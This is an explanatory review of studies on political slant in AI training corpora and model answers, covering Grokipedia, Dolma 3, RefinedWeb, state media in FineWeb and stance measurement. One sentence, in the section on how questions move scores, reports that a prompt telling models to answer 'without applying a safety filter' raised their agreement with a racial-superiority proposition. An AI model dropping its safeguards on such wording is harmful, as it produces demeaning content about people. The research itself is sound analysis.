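A Republican at +0.5 moves right by 0.18, a Democrat at −0.6 moves left by 0.07, and a Democrat at −0.3 hardly moves. The Democrats' average stays in place because moderate Democrats move right and the most liberal ones move left.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party. But the equation also moves someone at zero to the right by 0.067, and the point that doesn't move is near −0.3, well inside the Democratic range. The stretch therefore isn't symmetrical around zero, although this doesn't prove that Grokipedia favours conservatives, because zero on a scale of congressional votes isn't necessarily the political centre.

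The study found no sign that Grokipedia gives extra help to politicians whom Musk supported. In races where his political action committee spent at least $100,000, entries on 27 Republicans shifted right by an average of 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in comparable races where it spent nothing. The sample is too small to rule out an extra shift of up to about 0.07.

The main doubt about the study is still that its classifier doesn't separate describing a position from taking a side. The DeWine sentence does both, since "pro-life" is the movement's own term and "a longstanding opponent of abortion" would have reported the same fact. The greater length of Grokipedia's articles doesn't seem to explain the steeper slope, because its lean was still about twice as steep in the third of pairs closest in length. But two articles of equal length can devote different amounts of space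 to politics. Koch and Posztos say that only labelling individual sentences can separate description from side-taking.

### Favouring the right and stretching the spectrum

Both studies find that a politician's ideology affects the text more on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Their conclusions seem to differ because the judges in the first study rated whether an article was for or against its subject, while the classifier in the second estimated which side its author supported. Three sentences about the invented politicians Alvarez, a Democrat, and Brandt, a Republican, show how these two measures can give different answers.

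| Sentence | Toward the subject | Author seems to support |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt, a champion of family farms, fought to end the death tax. | favourable | conservatives |
| Alvarez, a champion of working families, fought to make the rich pay. | favourable | liberals |
| Alvarez, a reliable vote for big government, fought to keep the death tax. | unfavourable | conservatives |

An encyclopedia full of sentences like the first two would widen the gap between left and right without favouring either side, since it would describe each politician as their own supporters do. One full of sentences like the first and third would favour the right, since it would describe both politicians as conservatives do. Grokipedia may well contain a mixture. In the February snapshot, its biographies of Democrats scored higher than Wikipedia's for both liberal support (by 0.043) and conservative support (by 0.044).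 This could come from combining the second and third kinds of sentence, or from writing more about politics.

Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. If so, its articles should be about equally warm toward the left and the right, but the four judges found them warmer toward the economic right. This is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless Grok treats American politicians differently from others. That remains possible because only 75 of the 1,394 politicians in the judges' study were American. Having the four judges rate the 1,614 American biographies would test whether it does.

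## What slant do whole training corpora show?

Language models learn mostly from ordinary web pages, and encyclopedias are a tiny part of their training text. In the open corpora researchers have examined, about one document in twenty takes a political side, and left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by roughly two to one. The direction of this lean is better supported than its size, because small labelling errors could change the ratio a great deal.

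### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents in three corpora

Ceron and colleagues made the most detailed measurements. They drew random samples from Dolma 3, RefinedWeb and The Pile and used language models to label each document as left, right or neutral.

| Corpus | Documents labelled | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
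| RefinedWeb | 200,000 | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 200,000 | 3.9% | 1.5% | 2.55 |

Random sampling error has little effect on these results. When Ceron and colleagues sampled an older version of Dolma, a sample of 100,000 documents was 4.1% left and 1.5% right, and a sample of 200,000 was 4.3% left and 1.6% right.

To find out what the neutral documents were about, they pooled 30,000 of them from pretraining and post-training data and sorted them into 100 topics. The largest clusters included casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic. A cluster on government and elections held 658 documents, or about 2%. Political text is therefore rare, but training corpora are large enough to contain a lot of it. At Dolma 3's rates, a billion documents would include about 38 million left-leaning and 22 million right-leaning ones.

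Selecting text for quality may increase the lean. For Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the ratio was 2.75 in the main pretraining text and 3.12 in the more carefully chosen text used for midtraining. In an earlier version of the paper, established news outlets among the 25 most common sources in the main text supplied 11% of the left-leaning documents and 7% of the right-leaning ones. In the midtraining text, the shares were 14% and 1%. The right-leaning documents there came almost entirely from blogs and sites such as Conservapedia, while Wikipedia was a notable source of left-leaning ones. A filter that favours professional prose would produce this pattern without anyone intending it, though the two collections also differ in other ways.

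Dolma's ratio fell from 2.75 for Olmo 2 to 1.77 for Olmo 3, but this may reflect a change in labelling rather than more balanced text. The Olmo 2 figures first appeared in the earlier version of the paper, which used a different classifier.

### How well the classifier did on news articles

The current classifier combines two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, and labels a document as slanted if either model does. This rule catches more slanted documents than either model would alone, but it also includes the false positives of both. If each model wrongly labeled a different 1% of neutral documents as left-leaning, the combined classifier would mislabel 2%.

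The test set was NewsLean, a collection of 4,434 articles from 94 of the most visited American news outlets in 2019. Human annotators had rated the articles from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right). Ceron and colleagues used these ratings to sort the articles into 1,148 left-leaning, 627 right-leaning and 2,659 neutral ones. The classifier found only 59% of the left-leaning articles but 75% of the right-leaning ones, so it gave the test set a left-to-right ratio of about 1.4 instead of 1.8.

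By the same classifier's labels, Dolma 3 has 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 1.4 in NewsLean, a sample of popular American news. The comparison is reliable only if the classifier makes similar mistakes on both, and it may not, because a web corpus like Dolma 3 contains many blogs, forum posts and shop pages, while NewsLean contains none.

### What classifier errors could do to the ratio

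Besides missing political documents, the classifier can label neutral ones left or right. Neutral documents are so common that even a low error rate on them can produce a large share of the political labels.

Let $L$ and $R$ be the measured shares of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, and let $n$ be the true share of neutral ones. Suppose that the classifier wrongly calls a fraction $a$ of the neutral documents left and a fraction $b$ right. Ignoring documents that it assigns to the opposite side, the true ratio is

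$$\frac{(L - a\,n)\,/\,0.59}{(R - b\,n)\,/\,0.75}$$

Each bracket subtracts the neutral documents that the classifier mislabeled as political, and the division adds back the political documents it missed. The table applies the formula to Dolma 3. The error rates in the first two columns are illustrative, not measured.

| Neutral documents wrongly called left | Neutral documents wrongly called right | True left share | True right share | True ratio |
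|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6.5% | 2.9% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 2.2 |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 0.7 |

With the lower error rates, the true lean is somewhat larger than the measured 1.77. If the classifier mislabels about 2.6% of neutral documents as left-leaning, the two sides are equally common, and at 3%, right-leaning documents are more common. The confidence interval of 1.73 to 1.82 covers only sampling error, not this uncertainty about the classifier.

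An error rate of 3% seems unlikely for Dolma 3. It would mean that three quarters of the documents labelled left were really neutral. These mistakes would also outnumber all the neutral documents on government and elections, if Dolma 3 has about as many as the pooled sample, although pages about schools, health or identity could also be mislabelled. Results on news articles suggest that the error rate could be high, since Llama 3.1, the classifier in the earlier version of the paper, wrongly called 14.1% of NewsLean's neutral articles left and 5.5% right. But a neutral news article about Congress is much easier to mistake for a partisan one than a page about Python is, and a rate of 14.1% is impossible for Dolma 3 because only 3.84% of all its documents were labelled left.

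Ceron and colleagues' other test set, StancePol, contains 200 hand-labelled documents, whose stance labels they converted into left and right. They chose these documents for their closeness to policy statements, so the set can't be used to measure how often the classifier labels non-political text, such as a recipe, as left or right. A better test would be to have people read 400 random documents that the classifier had labelled left and 400 that it had labelled right. This would give the share of mistakes on each side to within about five percentage points.

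### Checking the result against news outlets

The separate check based on news domains assigns each page to a side by its publisher, so a classifier that misreads a neutral page as left-leaning can't change that assignment. In the three corpora it covers (Dolma 3, its midtraining counterpart and RefinedWeb), left-leaning outlets supplied between 79.9% and 85.9% of the matched documents.

But the list has 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, so comparing documents per outlet is fairer. In the three corpora, the average left-leaning outlet supplied about 1.6, 1.5 and 1.1 times as many documents as the average right-leaning one. This lean is in the same direction as the one the classifier found, but it is smaller, and in the third corpus it nearly disappears.

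Whether to make this adjustment depends on what counts as a neutral corpus. The adjusted figures are appropriate if a neutral corpus would draw equally on each outlet, while the unadjusted ones, which range between about 4 to 1 and 6 to 1, are appropriate if it would contain equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning news. The check also isn't fully independent of the classifier's validation, since the outlet ratings come from the same human labels in NewsLean. If those annotators shared a lean, it would affect both.

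A different list of outlets gives a different picture. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined FineWeb, an English collection that the company Hugging Face filtered from Common Crawl. Using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, they found that strongly partisan sources on the right supplied 24.8% of the text in 2025 and those on the left 22.4%, up from 19.3% and 18.9% in 2020. (These must be shares of the text from rated sources, since most of the web has no rating.)

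The two results are compatible. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted only strongly partisan sources, so a moderately left-leaning newspaper would add nothing to their figure for the left. They also counted tokens instead of documents and included the sources' non-political text. A corpus could contain similar amounts of text from the two extremes and much more from the moderate left than from the moderate right.

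They mainly studied how future corpora could change as websites ask AI companies' crawlers (the programs that copy web pages) to stay away. Many news outlets had done so by 2025. Of the outlets rated politically neutral, 58.0% blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. If crawlers obey, new text will contain less neutral news and relatively more from the right. However, left and right barely differed when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti classified about 15,000 websites by who shared their links on Twitter. The crawler was blocked by 7.3% of sites with a strongly Democratic audience, 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican one, and 18.5% of those with a balanced audience. The loss of sources in the middle is thus a more reliable finding than the difference between left and right.

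### What the two sides write about

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents mostly cover the same subjects. Ceron and colleagues listed the 20 most common topics on each side of Dolma 3, and 16 appeared on both lists. The shared topics included Donald Trump and elections, Israel, China and war, policing and guns, climate change, and city budgets.

| Corpus | Common topics only on the left | Common topics only on the right |
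|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | LGBTQ and Black communities; affordable housing and energy; gender equality; racism and social media | net neutrality; markets and prices; Congress and taxes; Christianity |
| The Pile | renewable energy; universities; gender equality; farming and animals; environmental films | markets and prices; crime, children and abortion; guns and policing; schools; Christianity |

The overlap suggests that the classifier isn't simply sorting documents by subject, but the topics found on only one side leave more room for doubt. The keywords for the Christianity cluster include "Jesus", "church", "Bible" and "faith", which would be just as common in a sermon with no political message. Some of the right-leaning documents may be ordinary religious writing, and some of the left-leaning ones may be ordinary advice about avoiding gender stereotypes.

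Left- and right-leaning documents make different arguments about the same subjects. For the earlier version of the paper, Ceron and colleagues had GPT-5 summarise up to 300 documents from each of the largest clusters. On climate, the right-leaning documents stressed economic stability and expressed caution about rapid regulation, while the left-leaning ones stressed urgency and the authority of science. On animals and food, the right-leaning documents focused on personal responsibility and stewardship, and the left-leaning ones on suffering and plant-based diets.

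### Positions on particular policies

A ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents does not show the large differences between issues. Ceron and colleagues therefore also scored the overall stance of the slanted documents on each of eight policies, from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in support).

| Policy | Support, RefinedWeb | Oppose, RefinedWeb | Score, RefinedWeb | Score, The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
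| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | +0.59 | +0.54 |
| Liberal society | 2,044 | 641 | +0.52 | +0.51 |
| Expanded social welfare | 658 | 310 | +0.36 | +0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | −0.47 |

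All eight scores in both corpora are on the left by Ceron and colleagues' definitions, which count "liberal economic policy" (free markets and deregulation) as right-wing. The size of the slant varies widely. Documents favouring more environmental protection outnumber those against it by almost four to one, while documents on migration are split almost evenly.

Part of this variation comes from which side writes about an issue more often. RefinedWeb has 2.27 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. If both kinds were equally likely to discuss a policy and always took their own side, every score would be (2.27 − 1) / (2.27 + 1), or 0.39 in the left's direction. The environment scores well above 0.39, perhaps because right-leaning writers discuss it less. Migration and law and order both score well below 0.39, perhaps because right-leaning writers discuss them more, or because some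 left-leaning documents support stricter policies.

The pattern is very similar across corpora. The eight scores for RefinedWeb and The Pile have a correlation of 0.997, and the average correlation among the pretraining corpora is 0.96. Two corpora with no data in common could agree this closely because they sample the same web, but shared labelling errors would also make them look alike. Ceron and colleagues tested two models as stance classifiers on StancePol, where human annotators often disagreed. The models had an average precision of 0.77 and 0.78, so roughly speaking, a little over a fifth of the labels they gave were wrong.

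*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), which examines Google's C4 corpus on 15 politically sensitive topics, also finds strong progressive leanings on social and cultural subjects such as gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights. It finds a fairly even balance on economic subjects, whereas opposition to free-market policies is among the strongest leans in RefinedWeb and The Pile.

The C4 study bases its claim of balance on equivalence testing as well as ordinary significance tests. An ordinary test can miss a real lean if the sample is small, so finding no difference is not enough to show balance. Equivalence testing supports a claim of balance only when the data show that any lean is smaller than a limit chosen in advance. The study also corrects for the number of comparisons, since 15 separate tests at the usual 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average even if every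 topic were balanced.

The disagreement could come from the choice of economic topics or of documents, since Ceron and colleagues scored only those their first classifier had labelled left or right. The annotation also differs. For C4, a language model labelled the text while playing several invented people with different perspectives. This could reduce the influence of any one viewpoint, but the characters all come from the same kind of model and may share its lean. Running both sets of questions on a single corpus would show which explanation is right.

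### News from governments

A corpus can also lean toward a government, which left-right categories measure poorly. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion for articles from state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They found 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. They took each outlet's independence rating from the State Media Monitor database, which separates broadcasters such as the BBC from outlets such as Russia's RT, whose editorial line the state controls.

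In English text, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Their share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to about 0.18%, because state media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. The main change after 2024 was a steep drop in the number of pages from independent outlets, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers.

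The result also depends on which year's ratings are used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US government's international broadcasters, including Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

State media supply a much larger share of pages in languages with little text online. They account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, compared with 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese. In Uyghur, 58.5% of the state media pages come from government-controlled outlets, which is about a tenth of all Uyghur pages. But a high share doesn't always mean government control. State media supply 7.7% of pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and all of those pages come from independent broadcasters.

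Even when both sides of a dispute publish, one side can produce much more text. For a case study of the war in Ukraine, Li and colleagues used 215,984 English articles from controlled Russian outlets and only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The numbers were much closer in the countries' own languages, with 31,000 articles in Russian and 17,951 in Ukrainian. A Russian article might say that Crimea "rejoined Russia", and a Ukrainian one that Russia annexed it.

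Li and colleagues also tested retrieval, in which a program searches a collection for relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt, without further training. They asked four models, in the languages of the countries with competing claims, who owned each of 251 disputed territories. Adding articles from a country's state media to the prompt shifted the answers toward that country's claims, especially when the articles were in English and so aimed at foreigners.

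They measured the effect by how much more often a model agreed with Wikipedia when asked in the language of the country that controls a territory than when asked in the languages of rival claimants. With English-language state media, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R agreed more than twice as often in the controlling country's language, a relative gap of over 100%. Searching the state media of all the claimants together made answers more consistent across languages.

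State media lowered the models' factual accuracy in 8 of 16 comparisons, left it unchanged in 6 and raised it in 2. But Li and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with Wikipedia, which unfairly favors the Wikipedia articles they used for comparison. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The experiment is good evidence that slanted text in a prompt can sway an answer, but it can't show what the same text does when it makes up 0.2% of the training data.

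### Commercial corpora and other languages

None of these measurements covers the text used to train the leading commercial models, and that text may differ from the open corpora in ways that affect its slant, partly because of licensing. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others, which they attribute to licensing deals. Two companies that crawl the same public web could therefore end up with different newspapers in their training data. But blocking rules don't reliably show what a company has, because it may have copied a site before the site blocked its crawler. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), another study of these rules, cautions that they can't establish whether a proprietary training set includes a site.

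Even less is known about other languages. Ceron and colleagues removed non-English documents before labelling, and C4 and FineWeb are both in English. The state media dataset covers many languages, but it identifies a text's publisher, not its position in domestic politics. It also under-represents countries such as India, where state media are mainly radio and television. Repeating the left-right measurements in Hindi or Polish would take more than translating the prompt, because a classifier tested on American news may not recognise what counts as left or right in Indian or Polish politics.

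## Do models' answers line up with the slant of their training data?

Researchers have compared a few open models with their training text and usually found that both lean the same way on the same policies. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the text causes the model's slant, because open corpora are so alike that a model's answers also match text it wasn't trained on. The comparison also depends on a score for the model's slant, which can change with the wording, language and format of the questions.

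### Policy statements in many wordings

Researchers usually score a model by asking whether it agrees with a list of statements. Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from seven European countries' voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. For example, agreeing that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week counts as support for an expanded welfare state.

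Models often change their answer when the wording changes, so each statement has six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. Combining these with 12 sets of instructions gives 72 prompts per statement. The model answers each prompt 30 times, which makes 2,160 answers per statement and about 516,000 in all. The stance of model *m* on policy *p* is then

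$$\text{stance}_{p,m} = \frac{1}{|J_p|}\sum_{j \in J_p} a_{pj}\, r_{mj}$$

where $J_p$ is the set of statements about the policy and $r_{mj}$ is the model's response to statement *j*, from −1 (disagrees) to +1 (agrees). The term $a_{pj}$ is +1 if agreeing with the statement supports the policy and −1 if it opposes it. Suppose a policy has three statements, the model's responses are +0.9, +0.5 and −0.7, and agreeing with the third would oppose the policy. The stance is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 3, or +0.7.

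A stance near zero is hard to interpret. The model's answers may reflect a moderate position, or they may have little to do with the statements.

### How the questions move the score

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass, an online test from 2001. It has 62 propositions, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and scores respondents on two scales from −10 to +10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian). The models took the test in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other conditions. Most models' average scores were left-wing and libertarian.

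The language of the test often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Gemma 3 12B averaged −2.73 on the economic scale, so a shift of that size would still leave it on the left. Other changes had larger effects on single questions. In chat, a prompt telling the models to accept each proposition's premise "without applying a safety filter" raised agreement with a proposition about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-step scale. Letting Qwen 3 models reason before answering moved their economic scores left by an average of 0.33 points, although the two modes also used different settings.

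The order of the answers can produce a political score by itself. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic scale and +4.36 on the social one, which looks clearly authoritarian. To cancel out a preference for the first option, Debevc and colleagues repeated the questions with the answers and their letters or numbers in reverse order, and averaged the results.

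A model that ignores the propositions scores close to zero on both scales, as a centrist would. To tell the two apart, Debevc and colleagues measured the share of each model's most likely answers that pointed in the left-libertarian direction. A model that ignores the content would score 50%. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, scored 50% on both scales, so its central position is not evidence of centrist views. Gemma 3 27B scored 71% on economic propositions and 70% on social ones.

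Asking a model to be a centrist mostly made its answers milder. With that instruction, the share of Gemma 3 27B's economic answers that were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" fell from 61% to 21%, but 64% of its answers still leaned left.

### Scoring what a model writes

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", so some researchers score longer text instead. In a 2025 study, Rozado asked models for thousands of policy recommendations and for comments on politicians and other public figures. He scored the text with an index of party phrases and found that every conversational model he tested wrote more like Democrats than Republicans.

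Rozado also tested two models given extra training on partisan text, and their results add to the doubt about whether zero on this index is neutral. The left-wing model used far more Democratic than Republican phrases, but the right-wing model used only slightly more Republican than Democratic ones. If a deliberately right-wing model scores just right of zero, an even-handed one might well score left of it.

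Rozado also had GPT-4o-mini label the recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and label the sentiment toward 290 public figures. The conversational models leaned left on both measures. GPT-4o-mini could see the names, so some of the sentiment gap may come from its labeling.

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested whether the language of a request changes what a model writes. They gave each of four models 36,000 prompts, which combined 60 political issues with 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss or the outline of a report, in three framings and in both English and Chinese. They then chose a language model by comparing six candidates with human labels, and used it to rate each response from "only pro" to "only con".

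On issues about China, the share of DeepSeek-V3's responses that were entirely favourable rose from 10.9% in English to 30.2% in Chinese. For Llama 3.3, an American model, it rose from 7.0% to 16.7%. Averaged over all issues, language affected the responses slightly more than whether the model was American or Chinese, although the developer's country mattered more on most American issues. A model may therefore have no single stance to compare with a corpus. Ceron and colleagues avoid this problem by using English for both the questions and the training text, but their results may not hold in other languages.

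In *Clash of Languages*, a larger test from November 2026, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues had 11 models from five countries write passages for, against and neutral on each of 14 topics, in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they trained a simple classifier to separate the "for" passages from the "against" ones by their embeddings, then used it to score the neutral passages. This method treats the midpoint between a model's "for" and "against" passages as neutral, so it doesn't require a definition of neutral wording in each language. But the midpoint is only neutral if the two sides are equally partisan.

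The neutral passages shifted with the language of the prompt. Amayuelas and colleagues also compared the "for" and "against" passages directly and graded 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. These pairs were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change and favoured the same side in all 11 models.

### Developers' tests of even-handedness

AI companies run similar paired tests on their own models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, nearly all about American politics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as arguments for Democratic healthcare policies and arguments for Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. A pair with three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low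 score.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | no |
| Grok 4 | 96% | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | no |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | yes |

The differences among the top four models are too small to matter. The comparison with GPT-5 is imperfect because only some of the models had a system prompt, and Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably change a model's even-handedness. A model's answers can therefore become more balanced without any change to its training text.

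Using a Claude model to grade Claude could bias the results, so GPT-5 graded some of the same pairs. It agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of them, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The largest disagreement was over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

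OpenAI's own test found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of the company's earlier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). These scores are for models that are now old, but testing continues, and Anthropic's June 2026 report on a newer model includes a section on even-handedness.

A model's even-handedness differs from its stance. It could write equally good essays for and against a carbon tax, yet support the tax every time it had to choose a side on a questionnaire. To compare a measure of either with the training text, researchers have to use models whose training data is open.

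### Eight policies in the text and in the answers

Ceron and colleagues compared the stances of three open model families with the stances in their training text. For each pairing of model and text, they calculated Pearson's correlation, *r*, across the eight policies. An *r* of 1 means the model's scores rise and fall exactly in line with the text's, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

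| Model | Training text | *r* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | Dolma 3 (pretraining) | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, base | midtraining text | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3, after fine-tuning | example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, after preference training | preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, final version | preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
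| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average is 0.88, but five of the seven rows are about Olmo 3. The average falls to 0.82 with only one base model from each family, using Dolma 3 for Olmo. The result for Pythia, the oldest of the three, isn't statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the model's many invalid answers.

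The intervals are wide because each correlation rests on only eight points. The standard way to calculate one starts with Fisher's transformation, which turns *r* into a quantity with a roughly normal distribution:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

For *r* = 0.92, *z* is ½ ln(1.92 / 0.08), or 1.59. Its standard error depends only on the number of points, *n*, and is $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, or 0.447 for eight policies. The 95% interval for *z* is therefore 1.59 ± 1.96 × 0.447, which runs from 0.71 to 2.47. Converting the two ends back with

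$$r = \frac{e^{2z}-1}{e^{2z}+1}$$

gives 0.61 to 0.99, which matches the published interval apart from rounding. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in the model's stances that goes with the text's, and here that could be anywhere from 37% to nearly all of it. The rise from 0.92 for the base model to 0.96 after fine-tuning is far too small to interpret.

The way the policies are defined also inflates the correlations. Ceron and colleagues count support for four of the policies as left-wing and support for the other four as right-wing, so any left-leaning text or model will tend to have positive scores on the first group and negative scores on the second. A hypothetical model that supported all four left-wing policies and opposed all four right-wing ones with exactly equal strength would correlate with RefinedWeb's scores at 0.91, higher than the 0.88 for Falcon2, which was trained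 on RefinedWeb. Yet the hypothetical model's answers would not reflect how RefinedWeb's lean varies by issue, such as being strong on the environment and weak on migration.

The correlations are therefore good evidence that the text and the models both lean left, but much weaker evidence that the models learned the text's position on each issue. A harder test would reverse the signs of the scores for the four right-wing policies, so that every score measured how far left the text or model leaned, and then recalculate the correlations. There is some sign of a closer match, since law and order has one of the weakest leans in most corpora and the weakest in most models.

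### A model also matches text it never trained on

Even a perfect correlation could not show which text taught which model. The stances in the four pretraining and midtraining corpora correlate with one another at an average of 0.96, partly for the same reason of signs. Olmo 3's answers must therefore match RefinedWeb too, although Olmo 3 did not train on it. If the answers correlate with Dolma 3 at 0.92, and Dolma 3 correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.956, the lowest possible correlation between the answers and RefinedWeb is

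$$0.92 \times 0.956 - \sqrt{(1 - 0.92^2)(1 - 0.956^2)} \approx 0.76$$

and the highest is 0.99. Falcon2's correlation with its own training text falls inside that range.

Ceron and colleagues published only the correlation between each model's answers and its own training text. Publishing the correlations for every model with every corpus would show whether models match their own training text more closely than other corpora, but with such similar corpora and only eight policies, any difference would probably be hard to distinguish from noise. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that changing the text would change the answers.

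### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger test because it uses more questions. They come from 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, about which political scientists had already surveyed the public. One case concerned whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The court ruled that they could not, and 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed.

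Xu and colleagues asked eight models about each case 30 times, with six versions of the prompt, and recorded how often they sided with the court. To score a corpus, they searched it for documents containing keywords from the case, such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties. Llama 3 70B then rated how strongly each document supported the ruling, from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, compared with 0.76 between two human annotators.

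The answers of two early Olmo models correlated with the slant of Dolma, their pretraining corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. These correlations are lower than those Ceron and colleagues reported, but are based on four times as many data points. The confidence interval for 0.63 is about 0.36 to 0.80 by Fisher's method.

The survey, unlike the eight policies, allows the models' answers to be compared with those of Democrats and Republicans. The Olmo models matched Dolma significantly better than they matched Democrats, Republicans, the public as a whole or the court. A general lean to the left alone should have made their answers resemble those of Democrats, so this result suggests that the models and the text also agree case by case. The pattern did not hold for Llama 3 70B, which matched its approximate training corpus and Democrats about equally well (0.53 and 0.48), or for BLOOMZ, a multilingual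 model, which did not significantly match any of the corpora.

The similarity between corpora is a problem here too. Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, three collections of mostly web text, correlate highly with one another, and six of the eight models matched all three. One of the six was GPT-4o, whose training text OpenAI has not disclosed. The match could also come partly from the annotator, Llama 3 70B. If its labels for ambiguous documents reflect its own opinions, the corpus will appear to share the opinions of language models. Ceron and colleagues face the same risk, because they used GPT-5.4 mini to label the stances in their documents.

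### Wikipedia and OpenAI's embeddings

Attributing a model's slant to one source, such as Wikipedia, is even harder. Rozado trained embeddings on Wikipedia articles and compared them with embeddings from OpenAI. The links between political names and positive or negative words were mildly to moderately correlated across the two sets.

He argues that Wikipedia most likely influenced the models. OpenAI has acknowledged training earlier GPT models on Wikipedia, and influence in the other direction is implausible because his copy of Wikipedia dates from 2022, before chatbots were widely used. But he accepts that a hidden third factor could have influenced both.

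News coverage is an obvious candidate for a common cause. Suppose that hundreds of newspapers report the fraud conviction of Brandt, the invented Republican, and that Wikipedia's article on him cites a few of them. Embeddings trained on either Wikipedia or the newspapers alone would place his name near words such as "guilty" and "fraud", and OpenAI's training text presumably contains far more news than encyclopedia articles. Word frequency could be another common cause, since it can distort embeddings regardless of what the words mean.

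Researchers could test this by training a third set of embeddings on web text without Wikipedia or its copies. If these matched OpenAI's embeddings as well as Rozado's Wikipedia embeddings did, the correlation would not be evidence that Wikipedia had a special influence. If the Wikipedia embeddings matched better, after allowing for what the two sets have in common, that would support his explanation.

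### Does the slant appear before post-training?

Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's post-training data leans further left than its main pretraining text. The example answers used for fine-tuning contain 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the preference data contains 4.46, compared with 1.77 in the pretraining text. Political documents are rarer in post-training, at about 2.5% of the total. The stance is significantly stronger in the example answers than in the pretraining text on five of the eight policies, and in the preference data on three. The contrast was similar for Olmo 2, where 1,466 of the example answers supported a liberal society (civil rights, gender equality and protection for minorities) and 43 opposed it.

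Some of these documents may not be political in the ordinary sense. Two of the most common topic clusters in the slanted example answers have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful", "respectful" and "inclusive". They probably include many polite refusals to write something offensive, and a classifier could easily label a refusal that praises diversity as left-leaning. Because so few of the documents are political, even a low error rate can substantially change the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning answers. If the classifier wrongly called 1% of the neutral example answers left-leaning and none right-leaning, correcting those errors would reduce the ratio from 6.28 to about 3.6.

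The ratio is an even rougher guide for preference data. A model learns from the difference between a better and a worse answer, so a pair of left-leaning answers won't necessarily shift the model left or right.

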